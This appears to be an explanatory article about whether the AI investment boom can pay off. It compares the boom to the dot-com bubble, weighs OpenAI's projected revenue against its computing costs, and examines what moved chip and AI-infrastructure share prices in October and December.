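The internet bubble supports both sides. Amazon's shares fell more than 90 per cent from their 1999 peak, but investors who kept them eventually made a fortune. Cisco, which sold networking equipment for the boom, was a good, profitable company, yet its shares did not return to their 2000 peak until late 2025. Dalio could therefore be right about the market and Hock Tan right about frontier models. OpenAI could change the software industry and still give poor returns to people who bought its shares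 at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

*The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade* (Chan, 2026) asks whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres. The projections allow a rough answer for OpenAI. If its revenue grew at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, it would total about $880 billion from 2026 to 2030. The projected computing bill of $856 billion would take nearly all of that, even with sales at ten times their present level.

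### Share prices on 12 October and afterwards

Chip shares fell on the day of the panel, and Intel's fell more than Broadcom's. 龙 attributes the falls to what the two men said. The timing is consistent with this, because the panel took place before American markets opened.

There are reasons to doubt that it was the main cause. AI shares had already dropped on 8 October after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed, and Firmus withdrew its offering the next day. Intel also fell further than Broadcom on 12 October, which would be an odd reaction to the panel because Hock Tan's harshest remarks were about AI developers and their investors, which matter more to Broadcom than to Intel.

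The news about OpenAI's flat revenue was more clearly connected with share prices in early December. Forlini reports that on 4 December shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell by 12 per cent and Nvidia's by 8 per cent. Nvidia also faced trouble that week after a Senate hearing with Jensen Huang, so its fall had at least two possible causes.
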